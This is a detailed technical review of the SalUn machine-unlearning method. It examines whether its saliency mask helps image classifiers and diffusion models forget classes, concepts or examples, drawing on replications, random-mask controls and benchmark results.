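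On CIFAR-100, the mask brought unlearning much closer to retraining, but a large gap remained. With 10% of the data to forget, SalUn's test accuracy was 6.3 points lower than the retrained model's and its membership inference score was 19.8 points higher. On Tiny ImageNet, SalUn's average gap from retraining was 6.10, compared with 15.46 for L1-sparse unlearning. Fan and colleagues give no Tiny ImageNet result for random labelling without the mask, so the mask's contribution there is unknown.

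Whether the hard mask or the soft version of SalUn does better depends on the network. The hard mask did better on ResNet-18, but the soft version had a smaller average gap on VGG-16 at all five forget-set sizes and on Swin-T at 10% and 20%.

On the transformer, SalUn has the better average gap at every forget-set size, but its individual scores are much less favourable. With 10% of the data to forget, its retain accuracy was only 86.3%, compared with 98.2% for unmasked random labelling. At 50%, SalUn misclassified 26.8% of the forget set and 23.8% of the retain set, while the retrained model misclassified 30.0% of the forget set and none of the retain set. SalUn got close to the retrained model's forget-set error mainly by becoming worse on all the training data, as masked fine-tuning had on ResNet-18. A developer who cared about accuracy on the retained photographs would probably choose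 the unmasked version.

### How much of the gain is due to tuning?

The masked and unmasked runs differed in tuning as well as in the mask. Fan and colleagues tuned both the update fraction and the learning rate (between 0.0005 and 0.05) for SalUn, but only the learning rate (between 0.001 and 0.1) for random labelling. An extra setting gives a method more chances to come close to the retrained model.

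The learning rate matters a lot. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) ran SalUn for ten passes at five learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1 and scored it with a measure called ToW:

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}})$$

Each Δ is the absolute difference in accuracy from the retrained model, as a fraction, so a perfect match scores 1. SalUn's score varied by 0.55 across the five learning rates, far more than the difference between most competing methods.

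Falcao and Cordeiro (2025), in *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning*, provide a useful check because they ran SalUn, random labelling and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate of 0.01. They used ResNet-18 and ten passes, and averaged over five runs. Their retrained model on CIFAR-10 was almost identical to the original one, with a forget-set error of 5.21% and a membership inference score of 13.3% at the 10% setting. The table compares average gaps. Those for the rerun were calculated from the gaps they report on each measure.

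| Dataset and forget set | Original: random labelling | Original: SalUn | Rerun: random labelling | Rerun: SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 7.15 | 1.15 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 6.65 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 20.20 | 7.54 | 22.68 | 19.20 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 15.90 | 5.00 | 21.96 | 18.61 |

SalUn's score on CIFAR-10 replicates well. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* also measured it, at 1.21. The poor score of random labelling *without* the mask does not replicate. Its membership inference score was 15.8% in the rerun, not 37.4%, leaving little for the mask to improve. The mask's benefit shrank from 6.0 points to 0.6 when forgetting 10% of the data, and from 4.0 to 0.1 when forgetting 50%.

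It is not clear why the original baseline was so much weaker. Fan and colleagues searched a range of learning rates that included 0.01, so choosing the one with the smallest average gap should have produced a baseline about as good. They may have chosen the learning rate by a different criterion, or the two implementations may differ.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, SalUn did worse in the rerun than in the original. At 10% forgetting, the baselines roughly match across the two, but SalUn's gap to retraining was 19.20 in the rerun and 7.54 in the original. Plain fine-tuning had a smaller gap than SalUn in the rerun, at 15.6. The most likely reason is that 0.01 is a bad learning rate for SalUn on CIFAR-100. If so, its strong original result depends on a learning-rate search guided by a retrained model. Even at the fixed rate, the mask reduced the gap by about 3.5 points.

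Falcao and Cordeiro found that data augmentation mattered more than the mask. *Data augmentation* means randomly altering the training images, for instance by cropping or rotating them, so that the network memorizes them less. When they used stronger augmentation for the original, retrained and unlearned models, SalUn's gap on CIFAR-100 at 10% fell from 19.2 to 7.8, which is more than three times the effect of the mask.

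Some later papers that report similar results do not provide further confirmation. *SEMU* (2025), for example, lists class-forgetting scores that match Fan and colleagues' baseline figures to the second decimal place, so they appear to be copied from the SalUn paper rather than measured again.

### Benchmarks on transformers and larger datasets

Results for SalUn differ across benchmarks that compare many methods. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) placed it third or fourth on ResNet-18, depending on the ranking, and second on TinyViT, a small vision transformer.

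Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) reported less favourable results in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*. They took transformers trained on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. The forget set had 3,000 photographs, of which the network had memorized a third weakly, a third moderately and a third strongly. They scored each method with ToW and with ToW-MIA, a variant that replaces forget accuracy with the membership inference score.

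On CIFAR-100, SalUn came close to the best method on accuracy alone, NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. SalUn had a ToW of 0.884 on ViT-Small, a standard vision transformer, and 0.833 on Swin-Tiny, compared with 0.888 and 0.851 for NegGrad+. The gap was wider on ToW-MIA, where SalUn scored 0.686 and 0.640 and NegGrad+ scored 0.845 and 0.831.

In an experiment with ViT-Small on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues divided the forget set by how strongly the network had memorized each photograph and unlearned the parts one after another, which improves most methods. SalUn's ToW was high, at 0.975, but its ToW-MIA was 0.582, well below the 0.895 of the original model with no unlearning. ToW-MIA was low because the membership inference test classified 52% of the forgotten photographs as unseen, compared with 11% for the retrained model.

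Unmasked random labelling had the same fault in Fan and colleagues' main experiment, where adding the mask appeared to fix it. The mask did not fix it on this transformer. Zhao and colleagues did not test random labelling without a mask, so the fault might have been even worse without one.

They also found that the best mask threshold was 0.1 for ViT-Small and 0.3 for Swin-Tiny. The Swin-Tiny value is in line with convolutional networks. They suggest that ViT's attention, which connects every part of the image to every other, spreads the relevant information over more of the weights. The evidence for this is weak, since SalUn's learning rate also differed fourfold between the two networks.

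SalUn's results were weaker on ResNets as well as transformers. With the same divided forget set, it had a ToW of 0.859 on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, compared with 0.919 for fine-tuning. On ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100, SalUn scored 0.665 and fine-tuning scored 0.863. Fan and colleagues had ranked SalUn above fine-tuning, but they used randomly chosen images and a different summary score.

The gap to retraining is widest on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues used 50,000 of its images with three larger transformers, and SalUn scored between 0.743 and 0.773 on a two-part version of ToW, lower than fine-tuning with all three models. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) removed 100 randomly chosen classes at once. Accuracy on the retained training images was 76.0% for the retrained model, 79.5% after fine-tuning, 22.1% after SalUn and 14.3% after random labelling. Random labelling without the mask was about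 62 points below retraining, and adding the mask reduced that gap by only about eight points.

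## In a classifier, would randomly chosen weights do as well?

Most classifier results for SalUn compare it with unmasked random labelling, so a comparison with a random mask is needed to show whether the gradient picks the right weights or whether freezing any half of them would help as much.

In July 2026, Habbati and colleagues compared a random mask with the saliency mask for forgetting whole classes. On their measures, the random mask did as well as the saliency mask, and so did using no mask. In an earlier comparison, which used a different unlearning method, the saliency mask did better than the random one.

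### One procedure, four choices of weights

Habbati and colleagues made ResNet-18 forget one class at a time, covering all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten of the hundred in CIFAR-100. With three random seeds per class, this gave 30 runs per condition on each dataset. Every run used random labelling with a retain loss for ten passes, at SalUn's published learning rate for CIFAR-10. Only the choice of weights differed:

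- the saliency mask, with the half of the weights that have the largest forget gradients
- a random mask, with half the weights drawn uniformly from the whole network
- a Fisher mask, with the half that have the largest average squared gradients
- no mask, so that every weight could change

They also reset the momentum of the frozen weights to zero at every step. Otherwise, the optimizer's momentum, which carries part of each update into later steps, could move a weight even when its current gradient is masked.

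The experiment also included two networks for reference, one retrained without the forgotten class and one left untrained. The retrained model got only 40 passes through the data, while the original got 182. That difference could affect how far the unlearned models appear to be from the retrained one, but it doesn't affect the comparison between masks.

Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero with all four choices of weights. Testing the outputs therefore cannot distinguish between them, so the study examined what remained inside the network.

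### Looking for the class inside the network

ResNet-18 turns each photograph into 512 numbers, called features, and its final layer, called the head, turns the features into a label. A linear probe replaces the head with a new one trained on data that includes correctly labelled photographs of the forgotten class. The score is the share of that class's photographs that the probe labels correctly.

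*Prototype recovery* needs only five labelled photographs of the forgotten class. The researcher averages their features to get a centre for the class, then checks how often other photographs of the class lie closer to that centre than to the centre of any other class. This works only if the class still forms a compact group, whereas a probe just needs a flat boundary that separates the class from the rest.

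Habbati and colleagues also used *equivalence testing* to check whether two masks give the same result. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, since it may find no difference simply because the data are noisy. They fixed a margin of five percentage points in advance, slightly more than the usual variation between seeds, and ran two tests, one for each direction of difference. The two masks count as equivalent if the data rule out a difference of more than five points in both directions.

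### The result on CIFAR-10

The table gives mean scores in percent. The probe scores for the random mask, the Fisher mask and no mask are calculated from differences the study reports.

| Condition | CIFAR-10: prototype recovery | CIFAR-10: linear probe | CIFAR-100: prototype recovery | CIFAR-100: linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 93.2 | 98.0 | 25.5 | 92.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 98.0 | 26.7 | 92.9 |
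| Fisher mask | 93.4 | 98.0 | 25.6 | 92.6 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 97.9 | 27.4 | 93.1 |
| Retrained model | 41.5 | 91.8 | 25.5 | 87.4 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | – | 22.4 | – |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of weights made almost no difference to prototype recovery, and every pair of conditions passed the equivalence test. The original model scored 94.3%, so unlearning had barely changed how recoverable the class was. The retrained model scored about 52 points lower, a gap that makes the test's five-point margin strict.

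The probe is weaker evidence than its equivalence results suggest. Its score was 98.0% after SalUn and 91.8% for the retrained model, a gap of about six points, so nearly any plausible result would count as equivalent under a five-point margin. The result is still convincing because the observed differences were at most 0.2 points.

Habbati and colleagues also let 10%, 30% and 70% of the weights change on three of the classes. The differences between saliency and random masks on CIFAR-10 stayed small, and which type did better varied.

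Probe scores are hard to compare across studies because the retrained model's score varies widely. For a ResNet-18 that had never trained on the forgotten class, Habbati and colleagues report 91.8% on CIFAR-10, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports 77.4% and Yong and colleagues report 45.1%. Differences between the probes probably explain some of this variation. Yong and colleagues trained theirs for ten passes at a low learning rate, while Habbati and colleagues fitted a logistic regression. A probe score therefore means little without a retrained model's score on the same probe. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) also found that new probes could recognize forgotten classes in the features of retrained models, except where performance on the remaining classes also suffered.

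### Why CIFAR-100 is less clear

On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery after unlearning was about 26%, the same as for the retrained model and only a few points above an untrained network. Many of the hundred classes look alike, so five photographs give a poor estimate of a class's centre unless the network has learned to separate that class from the others. The original model, which had learned to do this, scored 67.9%.

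The scores also varied widely between seeds. For pears with no mask, the three runs gave 3.8%, 5.1% and 48.2%. With that much noise, the tests could show neither a difference nor an equivalence between the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten.

Linear probe scores varied much less, differing by at most 0.6 points between any two conditions, and all conditions passed the equivalence test. They scored about five points above the retrained model. The CIFAR-100 evidence therefore also suggests that the choice of weights is unimportant, but it rests on one measure with little room to vary.

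### Support from a second study, and a doubt about the labels

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* had no random mask, but it did run random labelling with and without SalUn's mask. Its probe scores for the forgotten classes were close in all six of its experiments:

| Dataset and classes forgotten | No mask | Saliency mask |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 90.3% | 89.6% |
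| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 79.0% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 class | 58.0% | 55.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes | 57.8% | 56.5% |

The same experiments help show whether the mask protects accuracy on the remaining classes, a question Habbati and colleagues mostly leave aside. It helped only slightly, with a largest benefit of 0.7 points when forgetting ten classes of CIFAR-100. When forgetting 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the unmasked model was 0.2 points better.

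This second source matters because the labels in the Habbati study may not have been random. After unlearning, the network gave most photographs of each forgotten CIFAR-10 class the label that comes next in the dataset's list. It labeled airplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds, and so on, with trucks, the last class, labeled as airplanes. This happened with the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask. On CIFAR-100, whose list is alphabetical, it labeled apples as aquarium fish and pears as pickup trucks.

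Habbati and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the features, and take it as further evidence that the mask is unimportant. But visual similarity is unlikely to explain why automobiles were classified as birds rather than trucks. A program that always assigned the next label in the list would produce exactly this pattern. If so, the experiment still treated the masks equally, but it tested a variant of random labelling. Training a whole class towards one shared label might also help to keep its photographs grouped.

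There is one hint that this could matter. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* used a measure similar to prototype recovery, but computed class centres from many photographs instead of five. When the network forgot one CIFAR-10 class, recovery was 93.7% with the mask and 80.3% without it, so the mask left the class easier to find. When it forgot three classes, recovery was lower with the mask (68.5%) than without it (73.2%). Together, these results don't show a consistent benefit from the mask, but the masked and unmasked conditions were less alike than in the Habbati study.

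### Is the gradient concentrated in the late layers?

Habbati and colleagues attribute their result to where the gradient is concentrated. ResNet-18 has an initial layer, four blocks called layers 1 to 4, and a head. They squared the forget gradient of every weight and added up the squares for each part of the network. Before any mask was applied, layers 3 and 4 and the head together held about 92% of the total on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. They argue that any mask acts on an update already concentrated in those parts, so the choice of individual weights has little influence.

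As this account predicts, the features in layers 1 to 3 stayed close to the original network's with every mask, while those in layer 4 changed substantially.

However, the study's figures for how the mask divides among the layers imply that the late layers (layers 3 and 4 and the head) also hold about 94% of all the weights. A gradient spread evenly over the weights would therefore have about 94% of its squared total there, slightly more than the 92% measured on CIFAR-10 and well above the 81% on CIFAR-100. For the gradient of the random-labelling loss, which drives the updates, the late layers' share is about 99% on CIFAR-10, more than an even spread would give, but about 89% on CIFAR-100, which is less.

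On CIFAR-10, the saliency mask selected 67% of the weights in layer 1, 55% in layer 3 and 48% in layer 4, so it did not favour the late layers. A random mask selects about half of the weights in each layer. Both masks therefore leave roughly half of layer 4 free to change, and layer 4 holds three quarters of the weights. Layer size explains at least as well as gradient concentration why the two masks act in the same places.

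### How much do masks for different classes overlap?

The second proposed cause is that the saliency mask is not specific to the class it is meant to remove. Habbati and colleagues tested this by comparing masks with the *Jaccard index*, the number of weights that both masks select divided by the number that at least one selects. Two random masks that each select half the weights share a quarter of all weights and together cover three quarters, so their index is 1/3, or 0.333.

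On CIFAR-10, masks for two different classes had an average index of 0.397. A mask for a forgotten class and a mask computed from the retained data had an index of 0.395. Habbati and colleagues summarize the first figure with a "specificity index", which measures how far the overlap has moved from chance towards identical masks:

$$\frac{J_{\text{other}} - J_0}{1 - J_0} = \frac{0.397 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.096$$

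On CIFAR-100, where the overlap was 0.405, the result is 0.107. They read these low values as a sign that the mask is largely the same whichever class is forgotten.

The index would be 1 if the masks for all classes were identical (J_other = 1) and 0 if they were no more alike than random masks. A value of 0.096 therefore means that masks for different classes are only slightly more alike than random masks. An overlap of 0.397 corresponds to two masks sharing about 57% of their selected weights, compared with 50% by chance.

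The masks described earlier, computed from the same photographs with correct and random labels, were much more alike, so a mask evidently depends a good deal on which photographs are used to compute it. A direct test of class specificity would compare the overlap between two masks from separate halves of one class with the overlap between masks from different classes, but the study did not include this test.

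The appendix also reports that the saliency mask overlaps with a random mask exactly as much as chance predicts. Any mask would, however well chosen, because the random mask was drawn independently of it. The overlap is therefore not a sign that the two masks are indistinguishable, although the appendix treats it as one.

These problems affect the explanation but not the main result. They make the result more striking, because masks with largely different weights produced nearly the same outcome.

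### Freezing the late layers

Habbati and colleagues also tested their explanation directly by freezing layer 4 and the head, so that only the remaining 24.8% of the weights could change. If forgetting depended on updates to the late layers, it should have failed.

In all 60 runs on the two datasets, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to between 0% and 4%, and accuracy on the retained classes matched that of the retrained model. The network needed more training to reach these accuracies, typically two to three passes on CIFAR-100 instead of one. Updating early layers changes the values that reach the late layers, so random labelling can alter the final label without changing the late weights.

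The two measures of the features then gave different answers:

| Condition | CIFAR-10: prototype recovery | CIFAR-10: linear probe | CIFAR-100: prototype recovery | CIFAR-100: linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 93.2 | 98.0 | 25.5 | 92.5 |
| Layer 4 and head frozen | 92.1 | 96.8 | 59.0 | 92.2 |
| Retrained model | 41.5 | 91.8 | 25.5 | 87.4 |

The probe detected the forgotten class about as easily as before. On CIFAR-100, though, prototype recovery stayed close to the original model's 67.9% when the late layers were frozen. It fell to the retrained model's level only when those layers could change. Tripling the learning rate made little difference, with recovery at 59.4%.

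The explanation is therefore only partly right. As Habbati and colleagues acknowledge, a network can stop predicting a class without late-layer updates. But these updates do affect how compactly the class clusters in feature space, at least on CIFAR-100. This still helps explain why the saliency and random masks gave similar prototype scores, since both leave about half of layer 4's weights free to change.

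Even this conclusion is limited, because the test froze a smaller region than the gradient analysis covered. The 92% figure includes layer 3, but layer 3 could still change in this test and held about three quarters of the free weights. The test shows that layer 4 and the head, which carry most of the gradient, don't need to change, but it provides less evidence about layer 3.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* ran nearly the opposite experiment, using SalUn to change only the head and leaving the features exactly as they were in the original model. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, and accuracy on the other classes was slightly higher than when SalUn could change the whole network.

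Random labelling can therefore suppress a class using weights at either end of the network. This suggests a simpler reason why the choice of weights matters so little here. The method trains the network directly to give a different label, and very many sets of weights can produce that change.

### A control that favoured the saliency mask

A method that relies more on the selected weights might give a different result. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2025) tested one with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The method resets the selected weights, erasing what training had stored in them, and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The forget set was usually a tenth of the training photographs, all from two of the ten classes.

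They compared SalUn's selection rule with a random mask at an update fraction of 16%. The random mask had the same number of weights in each layer as the saliency mask, a closer match than in the Habbati study. The table shows the difference between each result and the retrained model's, in percentage points.

| Measure | Saliency mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set | 8.3 too high | 13.3 too high |
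| Membership inference score | 8.8 too low | 13.8 too low |
| Test accuracy | 3.5 too low | 1.9 too low |

With either mask, the model forgot too little of the forget set, but the saliency mask came about five points closer to retraining on the two forgetting measures. It also lowered test accuracy by 1.6 points more than the random mask did. Some of its advantage in forgetting may come from picking weights that matter for recognizing images in general, so that resetting them reduces accuracy more on all images.

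Torkzadehmahani and colleagues conclude that methods of this type succeed because they find the critical weights. That is reasonable for resetting, where anything stored in the other weights survives the first step, but it does not apply to SalUn itself. In their tests with random labelling, SalUn's mask did worse than no mask. Averaged over the same three measures, the distance from retraining was 3.6 points with the mask and 2.7 without it. For a forget set drawn at random from all classes, the distances were 4.0 and 2.8.

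They also asked whether a mask has to be tailored to the forget set. Their own rule multiplies each weight by its gradient and selects whole groups of weights, called channels. Computing the gradients on the forget set, instead of on all the training data, brought the result 1.2 points closer to retraining when the forget set was two classes, but only 0.4 points closer when it was randomly chosen photographs. A random sample resembles the rest of the training data, so its gradients are less likely to pick out different weights from those picked out using all the data.

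### Forgetting random examples

The Habbati study covers one architecture and the forgetting of whole classes, while SalUn's largest published gains came from forgetting randomly chosen examples. The two tasks may depend on different weights. A network can forget a class by no longer using its label, but to forget a single photograph of a cat, it has to lose what it memorized about that photograph and still recognize other cats. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) found that memorization of unusual examples is confined to a small set of neurons spread over various layers. If so, a good mask could help more with forgetting individual examples than with forgetting classes, provided that the forget gradient can be used to identify those neurons.

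The most informative missing experiment would test a random mask in SalUn's own setting, with random labelling, a forget set drawn from all classes, and the average gap as the measure. Fan and colleagues reported a random-mask control, but for a diffusion model. No reply to the Habbati study or replication of it seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

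## Does the mask help diffusion models forget a class or a concept?

SalUn can make a diffusion model forget a class or a concept while keeping most other images intact, but there is little evidence that the mask is the reason. Fan and colleagues compared the mask with a random one only through sample images for one forgotten class. In *LoReUn*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran random labelling with and without the mask on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and got almost identical scores.

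### Why classifier methods do badly on image generators

The class name or text prompt that guides a diffusion model is called the *condition*. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes part of it. Fan and colleagues used 1,000 steps for a small model trained on CIFAR-10 and 100 for Stable Diffusion. The network makes two predictions at each step, one with the condition c and one with no condition, and the sampler combines them:

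$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t|\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t|c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t|\varnothing)\big]$$

The guidance weight w controls how closely the image follows the condition. Fan and colleagues set it to 2 for the small model and 7.5 for Stable Diffusion. Both values exaggerate the condition's effect. At these settings the unconditional prediction contributes to every image, so unlearning that damages this prediction can worsen the images of every class.

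They first tried four classifier unlearning methods on the small model to make it forget airplanes. Gradient ascent and unmasked random labelling *over-forgot*, meaning they also degraded images of other classes, such as cars and horses. Fine-tuning and L1-sparse unlearning *under-forgot*, so the model still generated airplanes.

A likely reason is that the same weights remove noise for all classes. Gradient ascent raises the prediction error without limit, and nothing confines that error to airplanes. Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, because the retain set contains no airplane prompts and training never directly changes the model's response to one. Forgetting is easier for a classifier, which only has to stop choosing one label, than for a generator, which has to produce a complete picture and can build up small errors over a thousand steps.

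SalUn computes its mask from the noise-prediction error and trains the model to bring its output for the forgotten prompt closer to its output for another prompt. After forgetting cats, the model should draw another class when prompted with "cat". Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, found that SalUn did this on CIFAR-10, while their retrained model drew clear pictures with no recognizable cat. SalUn can therefore get a perfect forgetting score without behaving like a retrained model.

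### The three original experiments

In the first experiment, Fan and colleagues removed one class from the small CIFAR-10 model. SalUn took 1,000 training steps and retraining took 80,000, with the same batch size and learning rate. The team compared both with *Erased Stable Diffusion* (ESD), which trains a model to steer away from the forgotten prompt.

| Method | Images judged outside the class | FID on other classes |
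|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100% | 11.69 |
| SalUn | 100% | 11.21 |
| ESD | 100% | 17.37 |

SalUn matched retraining on both measures. SalUn and ESD are both listed with forgetting scores of 100%, but the accompanying text puts SalUn's score 0.84 points lower. The difference is small either way.

In the second experiment, Fan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes such as churches and golf balls. They ran SalUn for five passes through the data for each class. For the evaluation, they generated images with the prompt "an image of [class name]" and classified them with a model trained on ImageNet. They also added a second comparison method, *Forget-Me-Not*, which weakens the network's attention to the unwanted concept.

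| Method | Images judged outside the class | FID on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 99.82% | 1.22 |
| ESD | 99.40% | 1.49 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 42.54% | 1.30 |

SalUn and ESD both forgot the target classes almost completely, so they differ mainly in image quality. SalUn had the better (lower) FID for six of the ten classes, and ESD for the other four. ESD's clearest lead was on tench, a fish, with an FID of 1.22 compared with 2.53 for SalUn. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* later also found that SalUn had the better FID on average, at 1.55 compared with 1.71 for ESD.

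The third experiment removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Fan and colleagues used 800 generated images of nude people as the forget set and 800 of clothed people as the retain set. They computed the mask from a single prompt, "a photo of a nude person", but evaluated the model on a much broader set called I2P. Its prompts tend to produce inappropriate images even when their wording doesn't describe anything inappropriate, such as "a woman enraged, part by Jenny Saville, part by Rembrandt". SalUn's images contained the fewest exposed body parts in every category the detector covers.

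In a similar test reported by Huang and colleagues, the detector found 1,799 exposed body parts in images from the original model, 492 after ESD and 46 after SalUn. Feet, armpits and bellies made up 33 of those 46. Forgetting therefore extended well beyond the one prompt used in training.

A model can also lower this count by not drawing people. Li and colleagues found that SalUn sometimes lost the meaning of a prompt, and in one example it left out the person. Fan and colleagues reported no FID for the nudity experiment, so the harm to ordinary images of people is unclear.

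These experiments show that SalUn as a whole works well on the models tested. None of the three sets of results includes random labelling without a mask, so they cannot show how much the mask contributed.

### The random-mask control

Fan and colleagues tested a random mask on the small model, again with airplanes as the forgotten class. With the random mask, the prompt "airplane" produced noisy images, whereas the retrained model had produced clear pictures of other things. Images of at least four other classes also looked worse than with the saliency mask. They concluded that a proper saliency mask is important for unlearning in image generation.

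The pictures show a difference, but it is hard to know how general it is. They cover only one forgotten class, and the paper does not report how many random masks were tried. It also gives no forgetting score or FID for a random mask. The appendix extends this experiment and gives numbers, but only for SalUn, ESD and the retrained model.

The learning rate could also explain the noisy images. A rate that works for one choice of weights may be too high for another, and Fan and colleagues do not say that they tuned it separately for the random mask. If they did not, the comparison may show only that the learning rate suits SalUn's mask, not that the mask selects the right weights.

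It is still plausible that the mask matters more in a diffusion model than in a classifier. The classifier experiments showed that many different sets of weights can suppress a label, but a diffusion model also has to keep producing detailed images. A random mask might let unlearning change weights that are important for image quality and freeze weights that respond to the class name. Testing this would require quantitative results.

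The classifier study by Habbati and colleagues provides a template, because only the choice of weights differed between runs. A diffusion version would need some additions:

- all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with several random masks for each
- a forgetting score and an FID for every run, computed from the same number of images
- a second kind of random mask that frees as many weights in each layer as the saliency mask does
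- an equal search over learning rates for each condition
- a margin, fixed in advance, for how large a difference in FID would matter

If the layer-matched mask did as well as the saliency mask while the uniform random mask did badly, the benefit would come from choosing the right layers rather than the right weights within them.

Such a test would take only 120,000 training steps, one and a half times as many as retraining the small model once. This assumes four conditions (saliency mask, two kinds of random mask and no mask), ten classes and three repeats, which make 120 runs of 1,000 steps each. Generating the images and searching over learning rates would take additional compute.

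### What happens without the mask

Li and colleagues did part of this test while developing LoReUn, a method that gives more weight to examples that are harder to forget. For each CIFAR-10 class, they ran random labelling on the small diffusion model with and without SalUn's mask, and also retrained a model. The table shows three of the classes and the average over all ten. "Recognized" is the share of images that a classifier still places in the forgotten class.

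| Forgotten class | Retrained: recognized | Retrained: FID | No mask: recognized | No mask: FID | SalUn: recognized | SalUn: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 4.0% | 20.88 | 0.0% | 21.08 | 0.2% | 21.37 |
| Cat | 24.4% | 23.72 | 0.4% | 24.16 | 0.0% | 24.12 |
| Truck | 0.2% | 24.89 | 0.0% | 24.02 | 0.2% | 23.68 |
| Average of ten | about 5% | 24.46 | 0.22% | 24.15 | 0.30% | 24.02 |

The mask improved the average FID by only 0.13 and made forgetting very slightly worse. FID was lower with the mask for nine of the ten classes, all except airplanes, the class Fan and colleagues used to illustrate why a mask is necessary. The benefit may therefore be real, but it was at most 0.34 for any class.

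This result conflicts with Fan and colleagues' finding that random labelling without a mask ruins other classes. The learning rate may again be the reason. Li and colleagues used rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001, while the only rate Fan and colleagues give for SalUn on this model is 0.0001, the top of that range. A lower rate could have prevented the damage without any mask.

Similarly, the mask's benefit for classifiers on CIFAR-10 nearly disappeared when other researchers reran the baseline. The mask also made little difference in Li and colleagues' own classifier experiment. With a random tenth of CIFAR-10 to forget, the average gap from retraining was 1.39 without the mask and 1.40 with it.

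Their diffusion experiment had no random mask, so it does not directly contradict the original control, which produced noisy pictures. It does show that random labelling can work on a small diffusion model when every weight can change. For Stable Diffusion, there seems to be no published comparison of SalUn with either a random mask or no mask.

Near-zero recognition of the forgotten class does not match retraining. The classifier labelled 24% of the retrained model's "cat" images as cats, although that model had never trained on cats. The classifier has only ten labels and must assign one of them even to an unrelated picture. SalUn and unmasked random labelling both forgot more than retraining did, because they trained the model to draw a different class.

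The FID values here are about twice those in Fan and colleagues' experiment. FID depends on the number of generated images and on the reference set, so only differences within each study are informative.

### How SalUn compares on a larger benchmark

*UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) contains the broadest evaluation of SalUn on Stable Diffusion. It shares four authors with the SalUn paper, so it is not fully independent. Its dataset has pictures of 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on these pictures, made it forget one style or object at a time, and used a classifier to check the images the model then generated.

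Every picture has both a style and an object, so the benchmark can measure two kinds of damage. After the model forgets Van Gogh's style, for example, the benchmark checks whether it can still produce other styles and whether it can still draw dogs. The table shows SalUn and four of the eight methods it is compared with. *Concept Ablation* retrains the model to respond to the forgotten prompt with the output for a related, broader one, and *EraseDiff* is another method that fine-tunes the model with a retain set.

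| Method | Style forgotten | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object forgotten | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 61.1 |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 65.6 |
| EraseDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% | 86.7% | 94.0% | 48.5% | 81.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 46.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% | 54.2 |
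| Forget-Me-Not | 88.5% | 56.8% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 90.6% | 73.5% | 131.4 |

SalUn had the best overall balance of the nine methods. Its six accuracy scores average 92.4%, compared with 82.4% for EraseDiff, the next best. But SalUn's advantage is mainly in preserving the styles and objects it wasn't meant to forget. Roughly one in seven of its images still showed the forgotten style or object, far more than the 0.2% on Imagenette, and ESD was better at forgetting both styles and objects.

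The two methods also fail differently. After SalUn removed an object, the model usually drew another recognizable object, as expected from training on mismatched prompts. After ESD, it tended to draw images with no clear object, which the classifier labelled as sea or trees.

Zhang and colleagues then set a harder task, and neither SalUn nor ESD came close to being usable for it. The model had to forget a specific combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, but keep other dogs and other Van Gogh pictures. SalUn forgot only 42% of the combinations, and it kept 62% of other objects in the same style and 71% of the same object in other styles. ESD forgot 91% of the combinations but kept only 5% and 15%, respectively.

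The right prompt could also easily bring back the forgotten content. When the researchers used an automated attack to find such prompts, all nine methods' forgetting scores fell below 60%.

SalUn took about 11 minutes per request, compared with 103 for ESD. But it used 30.8 GB of memory, more than every other method except one.

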